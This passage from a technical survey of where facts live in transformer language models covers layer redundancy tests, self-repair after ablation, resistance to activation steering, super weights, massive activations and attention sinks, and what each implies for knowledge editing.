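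These results partly explain why edits work at so many depths. Hase and colleagues found this puzzling because rearranging layers usually does a lot of damage, but small rearrangements do only modest damage in the middle of the network, where fact-editing methods mostly make their changes.

### Removing blocks of deep layers

Gromov and colleagues tested how many layers they could remove from a model. They chose the block of $n$ consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike, measured by the angle between the two vectors at the last token. They deleted that block and repaired the model with a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

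Removing more layers barely changed accuracy on MMLU until a point where accuracy fell abruptly to chance. That point came after removing about 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. The best blocks to remove were mostly deep, but the final layer was almost always essential. A simpler method, which removes the deepest layers except the last, did badly before fine-tuning but almost as well as the angle-based method afterwards.

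The half of a Llama-2 model that can be removed with little effect on multiple-choice accuracy still contributes to other tasks. In Llama-2-70B, scores on grade-school mathematics and a test of common-sense reasoning fell as soon as any layers were removed, and in all the models the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with each removal. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers hold most of the knowledge needed for MMLU, while deeper ones help with reasoning. A deep layer may therefore matter a great deal to other tasks even if editing it does not change multiple-choice accuracy.

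### Replacing a layer and trading places

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of these tests. Garcia distinguishes replacement, which copies one layer's weights into another's position, from interchange, which makes two layers trade places. After each change, Garcia measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's using KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities are the same, and treats values below 0.10 as small. Either layer can replace the other, so the replacement score is the larger of the two divergences.

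In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, replacement scored below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 adjacent pairs. The exception was layers 0 and 1, at 2.60. Garcia also writes that every pair involving the last layer scored above 2.0, which contradicts the count of 22, so the last adjacent pair may be a second exception. Some non-adjacent layers also overlapped, since 98 of the 276 possible pairs passed, including most pairs among layers 3 to 12. The closest match was between layers 4 and 5, at 0.036.

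Whether adjacent layers pass seems to depend on the model's size or depth. Only one adjacent pair passed in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, while all but one passed in GPT-2 Large, which has 36. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* offers a possible reason. It fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more steps, each smaller. If so, a concept that takes one layer in a small model may take several in a large one.

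Qwen3-8B gave a very different result. Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers at most three apart. None passed the replacement test, but 18 passed the interchange test. Layers 25 and 26, for example, scored 0.334 for replacement and 0.056 for interchange.

The sum of additions explains how two layers can trade places when neither can replace the other. Running layer $i$ and then layer $j$ gives

$$x + g_i(x) + g_j\big(x + g_i(x)\big) \approx x + g_i(x) + g_j(x)$$

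provided that layer $j$ adds about the same vector whether or not layer $i$ has already written to the stream. If the same holds the other way round, the order makes little difference. Overwriting layer $i$ with a copy of layer $j$ gives roughly $x + 2g_j(x)$ instead, so the model loses one contribution and doubles the other. This would also explain why repeating the centre layer did more harm than skipping layers in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, because skipping only loses contributions.

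Garcia then used each score to choose a layer to delete and measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Block Influence, another similarity score, picks the layer whose input and output have the highest cosine similarity.

| Score used to choose the layer | Qwen3-8B: layer | Qwen3-8B: rise | Llama-3.1-8B: layer | Llama-3.1-8B: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 17 | 2.5% | 25 | 9.2% |
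| Replacement | 32 | 11.2% | 11 | 9.2% |
| Block Influence | 17 | 2.5% | 2 | 24.1% |
| CKA | 7 | 9.6% | not reported | not reported |
| None (random layer) | 10 | 6.6% | 3 | 20.2% |

In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layer that CKA selected raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer that interchange selected. Deleting a randomly chosen layer did less damage than deleting CKA's choice, although one random draw is weak evidence. Block Influence, another similarity score, did as well as interchange because it selected the same layer. But in Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than the random choice, and deleting its top three layers raised perplexity by 490%, compared with about 40% for the top three from either swap test.

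A ranking's top choice is also weak evidence of how good the whole ranking is. Across all the layers of Qwen3-8B, replacement scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how much deleting each layer harmed the model, compared with 0.57 for interchange scores, even though replacement's top choice was much worse. CKA and Block Influence were lower, at about 0.35. Garcia based these correlations on a small number of prompts.

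### Four properties that need not go together

Researchers may call two layers redundant on the strength of any of these tests, but the tests measure four different properties.

| Property | How to test it | What it suggests for an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | Compare the streams with CKA or cosine similarity | A concept that a probe can read at one layer is probably readable at the other |
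| Substitutable weights | Copy one layer's weights over the other's | If an edit changes one layer, the other may still do the same job |
| Exchangeable order | Make the layers trade places | Each layer contributes largely on its own, so an edit to one leaves the other's contribution in place |
| Dispensability | Delete the layer | Disabling the layer may remove very little |

Each property can be present without the others. Layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B can run in either order, but their weights can't be substituted for each other. Layers in Llama-3.1-8B have very similar representations, but some are much more dispensable than others. Usama and Jung grouped that model's similar layers, kept one layer from each group and fine-tuned what remained. Perplexity was 35 when they kept the layer that changed the residual stream most, and 450 when they kept the one most similar to the rest of its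 group.

Two layers can produce similar effects even when their weights are arranged differently. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium were the best match in Garcia's replacement test, but merging them by averaging their weights raised perplexity by 677%. An editor therefore can't assume that a weight change computed for one layer will have the same effect in its neighbour. ROME and MEMIT avoid this problem by computing the change from the keys of the layer they are editing.

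### Differences between models

The depth at which layers resemble each other also varies between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compares LLaDA-8B, the masked diffusion model that Park and Jo edited, with Llama-3.1-8B, which has almost the same architecture but predicts one token at a time. LLaDA's early layers had nearly identical activations over a range of 15 layers or more, while Llama's early layers were distinct and its later ones more alike.

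Much of the similarity between LLaDA's layers comes from a single entry of the activation vector, which is very large for every token and therefore largely determines the cosine similarity. Leaving it out of the calculation lowered the similarity, though LLaDA's layers still resembled each other more than Llama's did. The entry is important to the model's performance, since setting it to zero reduced accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems from 83% to 0%. Setting Llama's largest entry to zero reduced accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

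The early layers of LLaDA seem to have more spare capacity. When Conzelmann and colleagues set half of the weights to zero, LLaDA did better if more of the removed weights came from early layers, and Llama did better if more came from late ones. To test whether the training objective was responsible, they trained two small models that differed only in their objective. The average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the ordinary one, and among the last four it was 0.787 and 0.829. The diffusion objective appears to shift the overlap towards early layers, although the difference is much smaller than in LLaDA and neither small model had the dominant entry.

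These patterns do not show where to edit. Conzelmann and colleagues found that Dream-7B, which was initialised with Qwen2.5-7B's weights, has almost the same pattern of similarity between layers as Qwen, while LLaDA has a quite different one. But Park and Jo found that the best block for editing facts was the same in Dream as in LLaDA, and different in Qwen.

The pattern may not be fixed even within one model. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models for 3D geometry, cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that changing the objective used to score layers in Llama and Qwen models substantially changes which ones look redundant.

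### What a single-layer location means

If several adjacent layers contribute to a concept, a method that reports only one of them may be making an arbitrary choice. Their scores are then nearly equal, and small details determine which layer scores highest. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, for example, rewording the prompt moved the causal tracing peak. Knowing the neighbouring layers' scores is therefore as useful as knowing which layer scored highest. If the layers' scores differ by less than they vary between prompts, the evidence supports a range of layers rather than a single one.

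However, two neighbouring layers could be nearly interchangeable on ordinary text even if only one of them supplies a particular fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. Garcia's scores are averages over varied prompts, so the loss of one fact would hardly affect them. Individual prompts can also differ greatly from the average. For layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the average was 0.036, but the worst prompt reached 0.25.

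An editor can check this by disabling the concept's contribution at each candidate layer separately, then at several layers together. In the toy calculation, the answer remains when any one layer stops contributing but disappears when any two do. In a model that behaves this way, editing any single layer is not enough, so a sweep that edits one layer at a time would miss the combination that works.

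## How later layers offset an edit

When someone disables one part of a network, later layers often make up for some of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Ablating an important component can therefore make it look unimportant, and a behaviour can survive an edit made in the right place.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component affects the answer by two routes. It adds its output to the residual stream, and the output matrix converts that output into a change in each token's score, or logit. The output also changes what later components read. The direct effect is the component's contribution to the correct token's logit by the first route alone. The total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the component and lets later components respond.

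If nothing later responded, the two would be equal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's own direct effect. Suppose an attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part, adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. A ranking based on ablation would give this head 0.2, less than half of what it contributes, and a perfectly repaired head would score zero.

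Rushing and Nanda ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in the later layers, the components after the head partly made up for its loss, and other models behaved similarly. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Because the repair was usually incomplete, ablation can still identify most of the important heads.

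Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the normalisation scales up what remains. If the right token's logit is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 9.5. A 2% increase in scale raises this to 9.69, so the measured drop is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, by a measure that Rushing and Nanda consider only a rough guide.

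Another part of the offset comes from neurons that cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net contribution is $0.3x$. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons can produce much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect, though the neuron varied between prompts.

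### The Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed such "backup" behaviour in GPT-2 Small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found it in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, and named it after the monster that grows new heads. On 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact, they ablated the attention or MLP part of one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts.

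In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute far more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was ablated. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

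How later layers responded to an ablation depended on which layer was ablated. Early layers had little direct effect on the logit for later layers to restore, but ablating them did a lot of harm through the layers that use their output. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of its variance. Almost all of the compensation at that depth came from MLPs subtracting less from the logit, whereas attention contributed more when earlier layers were ablated. The last layers had few layers after them to compensate.

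The 70% figure does not apply directly to fact editing. McGrath and colleagues ablated components at the last token of the prompt, whereas ROME's edit targets the last token of the subject, where much of the effect on the answer is indirect.

### A graded intervention instead of deletion

Deleting a signal compares only two states of the network, so it can't show whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or has been opposing it all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) tried to separate these explanations by weakening a signal in steps.

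The team used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the team calls the core, accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict.

The team set the core to different strengths, or doses. If its activation is $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, the dose $\lambda$ sets it to

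$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of +1 leaves the core as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. At each dose, the team measured how much a later direction $r$, such as the output of a single neuron, supported the right verdict. To do this they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement at the corresponding dose, and recorded how much of the verdict's margin disappeared. The result followed an affine law, which is a straight line:

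$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the direction responds to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is what it contributes at dose 0. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. For an invented counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$, the law gives:

| Dose | State of the core | Counterweight's contribution |
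|---|---|---|
| +1 | Unedited | −0.3 |
| 0 | Signal removed | +0.2 |
| −1 | Signal reversed | +0.7 |

Removing the signal raises the counterweight's contribution by 0.5. In an ablation study, this increase would look like repair, although neither number in the law has changed. The paper's central claim is that the opposition exists before the edit and that deleting the signal only releases it.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The team fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then checked it at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the direction's range of response, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73). An editor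 might therefore be able to use the weights to guess which components will offset an edit before making it, although the weights don't give the sign of the slope.

The dose scale may also explain some of the noise in earlier studies, because it shows that the same deletion can have opposite effects on two prompts. Suppose the core's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 for the false one, which strengthens it.

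### How much of the repair is released opposition

The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at one token. The team chose directions whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks in general. The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1. The response levels off beyond full reversal, and an edit that drives an activation far outside its normal range might have other effects.

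A straight line is good evidence against a backup that stays inactive until the signal falls below some threshold. But a backup that gradually takes over as the signal weakens would also produce a straight line. The slope can be negative even when the direction supports the answer in the unedited model. With $\text{own}_r = 0.8$ in the example above, the contribution would be +0.3 before the edit and +0.8 after it.

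Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help produce "Mary", and eight others act as backups. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the backups as a group already promoted the right name before the ablation, with a combined direct contribution of +0.57, which rose to +1.68 afterwards. The two studies measure contributions differently, so they don't strictly conflict, but "released opposition" is a poor description of a group of heads that promoted the right answer both before and after the ablation.

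In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each source contributed to the repair on the same kind of prompt. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Heads known to suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 of that by suppressing it less. Other heads and MLPs supplied a net 0.51, and normalisation accounted for most of the remainder. The 0.51 could include reduced suppression from unidentified components, so reduced suppression might explain more than a third of the repair, but this has yet to be shown.

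Repair also depended on the model's size. In Pythia-410M, the response fully offset a loss of 0.5 logits. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5-logit loss reached the output, partly because the suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.2 logits before the loss, compared with 1.1 in the small model. The large model's backups still helped. After a loss of 0.85 logits, its margin fell by 0.58, compared with 1.02 when the team prevented the backups and suppressing heads from responding. Ablation scores may therefore be more misleading in small models, at least for this task.

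### Steering effects that fade

Later layers can also undo an addition to the residual stream. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate the emotions in short stories and steered it towards happiness by adding a probe's direction. When they steered at layer 8 alone, probes at the next few layers detected the change, but it soon disappeared and the ratings stayed the same. The effect lasted to the output when they steered at every layer from 7 to 14.

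They attribute the fading to self-repair but do not identify the components responsible. The choice of vector also mattered, since the difference between class averages worked at a single layer. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that probe directions often have little influence on the output. If an edit at one layer fades, it is therefore worth trying another vector before editing a block of layers.

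Whether later layers offset an edit can also depend on the edit's strength. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) steered diffusion language models at layer 6 to change their internal estimate of how far generation had progressed. By the final layers, probes read almost the same value as without steering, except when the target value was extreme.

A steering effect can remain vulnerable to cancellation through much of the network's depth. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, keeping any other changes it had caused in between. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came after roughly layer 18 to 25. Before that point, the layers had not turned the vector into a change that would last without it, so anything that cancelled the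 vector would also have cancelled its effect.

The shift caused by an edit does not always fade. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors trained for reasoning and found that the shift gradually changed direction as it passed through the layers, but always kept a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the original shift.

### Drifting back during generation

A model can also recover partway through a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering every token towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

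Such explicit, successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of the 70B model's steered responses and in fewer than 1% of those from each of the four smaller models. There were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. The measure misses recoveries that the model does not announce. The models differed in architecture and training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size causes the resistance.

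The model can restart without detecting that something has altered its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases from reading the text alone, compared with 2–3% under steering.

It is harder to explain why the model stayed on topic after a correction, because the steering continued. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text and 30.4 with an on-topic opening of matched length. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal response to the steering, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

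This differs from the Hydra effect, in which later layers respond while the model computes a single token. It also means that testing only the next token could overstate how well steering will hold over a long reply.

### Checking a removal with joint ablations

Self-repair can occur even when a component is only damaged. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. A weight edit can likewise damage the right component and leave most of the behaviour in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT succeed by suppressing the other pathways to an old fact, without erasing them.

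Scoring components one at a time can miss these pathways. In the GPT-2 Small example, removing the three main heads lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. A completely dormant backup head has no effect in the intact model, so scores based on its activation, gradient or single ablation in that model cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant head.

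Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate backup head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads ablated, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. Ablating other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the method was not just responding to general disruption. It was much less informative across 12 further tests, where its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12.

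An editor could apply the same procedure to layers by making the edit and then repeating the importance test on the edited model. A layer that matters much more than before is a candidate for the next update. Adding up single-layer scores can't replace this second test, because the sum can overestimate or underestimate the layers' combined effect. In *Accordion*, the harm from removing the second pass of three adjacent layers together was only 15–33% of the sum of the harms from removing each separately. For layers spaced further apart, it was 96–103%.

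The layer updates within one edit also need to be tested together. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) examined a side effect of MEMIT updates to five layers. The effects of the five updates applied separately summed to about 0.03, but applying them together produced an effect of 0.38. Leaving out any one update removed only about half of that combined effect.

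Even a removal that passes a joint test may not last through later edits. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower raised the model's loss on it from 0.05 to 8.91. Two later edits to unrelated concepts brought the loss down to 4.85. The model was still far from recalling the fact as well as it had before the erasure, but because unrelated edits can cause this partial recovery, an editor should repeat the removal test after every later edit.

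## Components whose disturbance damages the whole model

A transformer usually keeps working after an editor deletes one of its middle layers, because neighbouring layers overlap in function and later layers offset some of the loss. But disturbing some layers, and even some single weights, degrades many unrelated abilities. This can happen because many later computations read the component's output, because it sets the scale of the residual stream, or because no other part of the network does the same job. If an edit disturbs such a component, the concept may seem to be gone only because the model can no longer answer anything well.

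### Deleting one layer at a time

Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, removed one layer at a time from the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. For 21 of the 31 layers they could test, removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5 from a baseline of 5.47. The smallest increase was 0.22, for layer 12 (counting from 0). Removing either of the first two layers was catastrophic. Belrose and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Pythia-6.9B, where deleting any layer except the first caused a barely visible rise in perplexity.

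Basu and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which layers are dispensable without deleting them. They add a small disturbance to the embeddings and follow it through the network. If $h_t$ is the normal stream at layer $t$ and $\hat{h}_t$ the disturbed one, they compute

$$V(t) = \frac{\|h_t - \hat{h}_t\|^2}{\|h_t\|^2}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{V(t+1)}{V(t)}$$

The disturbance grows relative to the stream where $\rho_t$ is above 1 and shrinks where it is below 1. The team expected layers with $\rho_t$ close to 1 to be the safest to remove. In LLaMA-2-7B, $\rho$ was 1.04 at layer 12 and 9.41 at the first layer. Across layers, how far $\rho$ was from 1 correlated with the rise in perplexity at 0.46.

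That correlation is only moderate, and in Mistral-7B it was 0.12, which is not statistically significant. For LLaMA-2's second layer, $\rho$ was only 1.13, even though removing the layer was catastrophic. A value far from 1 is therefore a reason for caution, but a layer with a value near 1 isn't necessarily safe to disturb.

### The first and last layers

The first layers matter so much partly because they set the scale of the residual stream, whose norm grows about 11-fold in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The first layer's MLP also has little redundancy, since it uses nearly all the directions available to it. When Basu and colleagues heavily compressed this MLP's first matrix, one of 468 matrices in the model, perplexity rose from 23 to 459,927. Compressing the corresponding matrix in any layer from layer 3 onwards raised perplexity by less than 4.

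Those figures come from a crude compression method that ignores the model's activations. With a better method, the most sensitive type of component in GPT-2 Small was only about seven times as sensitive as the least. Larger models also tolerated more pruning. GPT-2 Small could lose about half the weights in its first layer before perplexity rose by 100 points, while Mistral-7B could lose 95%.

The last layers, by contrast, matter because few or no layers remain after them to compensate for their loss. Removing four layers from the end of Mistral-7B gave a perplexity of 62, compared with 8.2 when the best four layers to remove were chosen. In Qwen3.5-2B, the figures were 2,467 and 33. LLaMA-2-7B was much less sensitive, at 9.7 and 8.6.

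### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight from Llama-7B makes the model produce gibberish. They call such a weight a super weight. It is in the last matrix of an MLP, which writes into the residual stream. The table gives the average accuracy on seven tasks.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
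| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Set 7,000 other very large weights to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Set the super weight to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Set the super weight to zero, but restore the activation it produces | 721 | 50.1% |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight. Without the super weight, the model puts too much probability on common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, but the damaged model's top choice is "the", with a probability of 9.0%.

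Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they list. Most are in the first few layers, but OLMo-7B has one in layer 24 of 32, so checking only the early layers could miss some. Instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B had super weights at the same coordinates as the original models.

The last row of the table tests whether the super weight matters because of the one extremely large activation it produces. Restoring that activation after the weight was removed recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That may be an overestimate, because two of the seven scores in this condition match the original model's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery was about 31%. Both figures are well below full recovery, so the super weight must also affect accuracy in some other way.

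### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described these huge values. It defines a massive activation as an entry of the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA-2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 entries qualified in a short text. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The massive activations always appeared in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

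These activations hardly vary with the input. The largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. To test whether the model needs them, the team changed them once, in the layer where they first appear.

| Change to the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

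The model therefore depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text. They work like a constant that training could have stored as a separate parameter. Belrose and colleagues warn that setting a direction to zero in an ablation test can make the direction look informative when the model only relies on its usual value, so they set it to its average instead.

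The published locations of super weights and massive activations overlap. Yu and colleagues list a super weight in the second layer of Llama-2-7B that writes to dimension 2533. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in that dimension and one other, first appearing in the same layer. In Llama-2-13B, both teams identify the fourth layer and dimension 4743. In the original Llama-7B, setting the super weight to zero reduced the massive activation by 75%.

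### How one MLP produces them

In most recent models, the MLP multiplies two versions of its input before the last matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Since both factors grow with the input, the output can grow with the square of the input. An input nine times as large could produce an output about 81 times as large.

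Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single entry of the MLP's input triggers massive activations in each of six models. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is entry 894 of the input to the second layer's MLP. In one sequence of random tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. When the team gave the MLP random vectors, moving the largest value to entry 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to either of two other positions did not.

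Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, had explained the effect slightly differently, as the MLP amplifying inputs that point in one direction. Their derivation assumes that SiLU barely changes its input, which Mao and colleagues found to be approximately true in only one of their six models. On both accounts, a moderate change in an early MLP's input can have an enormous effect on its output. An edit to the weights that produce this input could therefore suppress a massive activation without changing the super weight.

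The layer that produces the spike varies between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two such layers in Qwen2.5-7B, the fourth and fifth. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the spike came from the seventh layer, a depth at which editing methods often work. They also found that MLPs or attention blocks near the end of the network cancel the spike by writing matching values of the opposite sign. Removing those late layers would leave the spike in place, but that can't explain all the damage, because the spike is present at only a few tokens.

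### Attention sinks

Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token, even when its content is irrelevant. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token and the length of that token's activation vector jump at the same layer, around the second. Sinks also tend to occur at the same tokens as massive activations.

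Normalisation connects them. Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream, which in simplified form is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Take a vector with 4,096 entries, nearly all of them about 0.2 in size, and two massive ones of 2,557 and −1,507. Its length is about 2,970, so normalisation turns the massive entries into about 55 and −32 and the ordinary ones into 0.004. The copy is almost the same whatever the token was, which gives later attention heads a constant they can learn to recognise. If an edit set the two massive entries to zero, the ordinary entries would become about 1 instead of 0.004. Every later layer would then receive a completely different vector at that token.

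Sinks seem to give heads somewhere to put attention they don't need elsewhere. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks and massive activations together keep attention from mixing the tokens' representations too much. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sinks bias some heads towards nearby words.

Neither massive activations nor attention sinks are necessary in transformers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed each without making the language model worse, and changing the normalisation removed massive activations while sinks remained. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a method called V-scale with the same result. A model trained with a different design can learn to do without massive activations, but removing them from a finished model that depends on them breaks it.

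### Why size does not identify super weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion experiment in ten models. In five of them, they set to zero super weights identified from activation spikes, and all five models collapsed. Setting two weights to zero in OLMo-1B raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. In the other five models, they set the two largest weights to zero instead, which had no measurable effect on perplexity or accuracy.

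The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that super weights do not have such influence in every language model, because they never looked for activation spikes in the five unaffected models. In one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues found massive activations and traced them mainly to a single column of the last matrix in one MLP. That model may well have super weights that ranking weights by size misses.

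Super weights are also poor targets for training. Training only the 4,096 highest-ranked positions in OLMo-1B lowered accuracy on science questions from 60.7% to 26.3%, about chance. Training the same number of random positions in the MLPs' last matrices raised it to 64.2%, though the team ran this comparison only once. An unlearning method that updates only the most "important" weights could therefore do much more harm than one that spreads its updates out.

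*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration in models that send each token through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. These models depend heavily on a very small number of experts, so anyone editing one needs to check individual experts as well as layers.

### Damage that depends on the task

Some layers matter much more for one kind of task than for others. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, zeroed all the attention and MLP weights in one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 60–80% when they disabled the most critical layers, which were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. On TriviaQA,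 the largest drops were only 10–30%, and no layer stood out.

The text usually remained fluent. When asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages per minute, the Qwen model without layer 23 set up the division correctly but gave 2,400 minutes instead of 300. It then converted 2,400 minutes to 30 hours instead of 40. Disabling the earliest layers, however, left the models unable to write coherent text.

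Mathematics may look more fragile than factual recall partly because its solutions are longer and one wrong step spoils them. But that doesn't explain why particular layers matter so much more than their neighbours. The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions trained further with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. An editor may therefore be able to reuse a map of critical layers for other versions of the same base model, though the study covered only two model families.

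Perplexity can miss this kind of harm and can also rank edits in the wrong order. When Basu and colleagues removed four layers from LLaMA-2-7B, choosing the layers with $\rho$ gave lower perplexity than choosing them with Block Influence (7.9 compared with 8.5), but also lower accuracy on four reasoning tests (65.1% compared with 68.2%).

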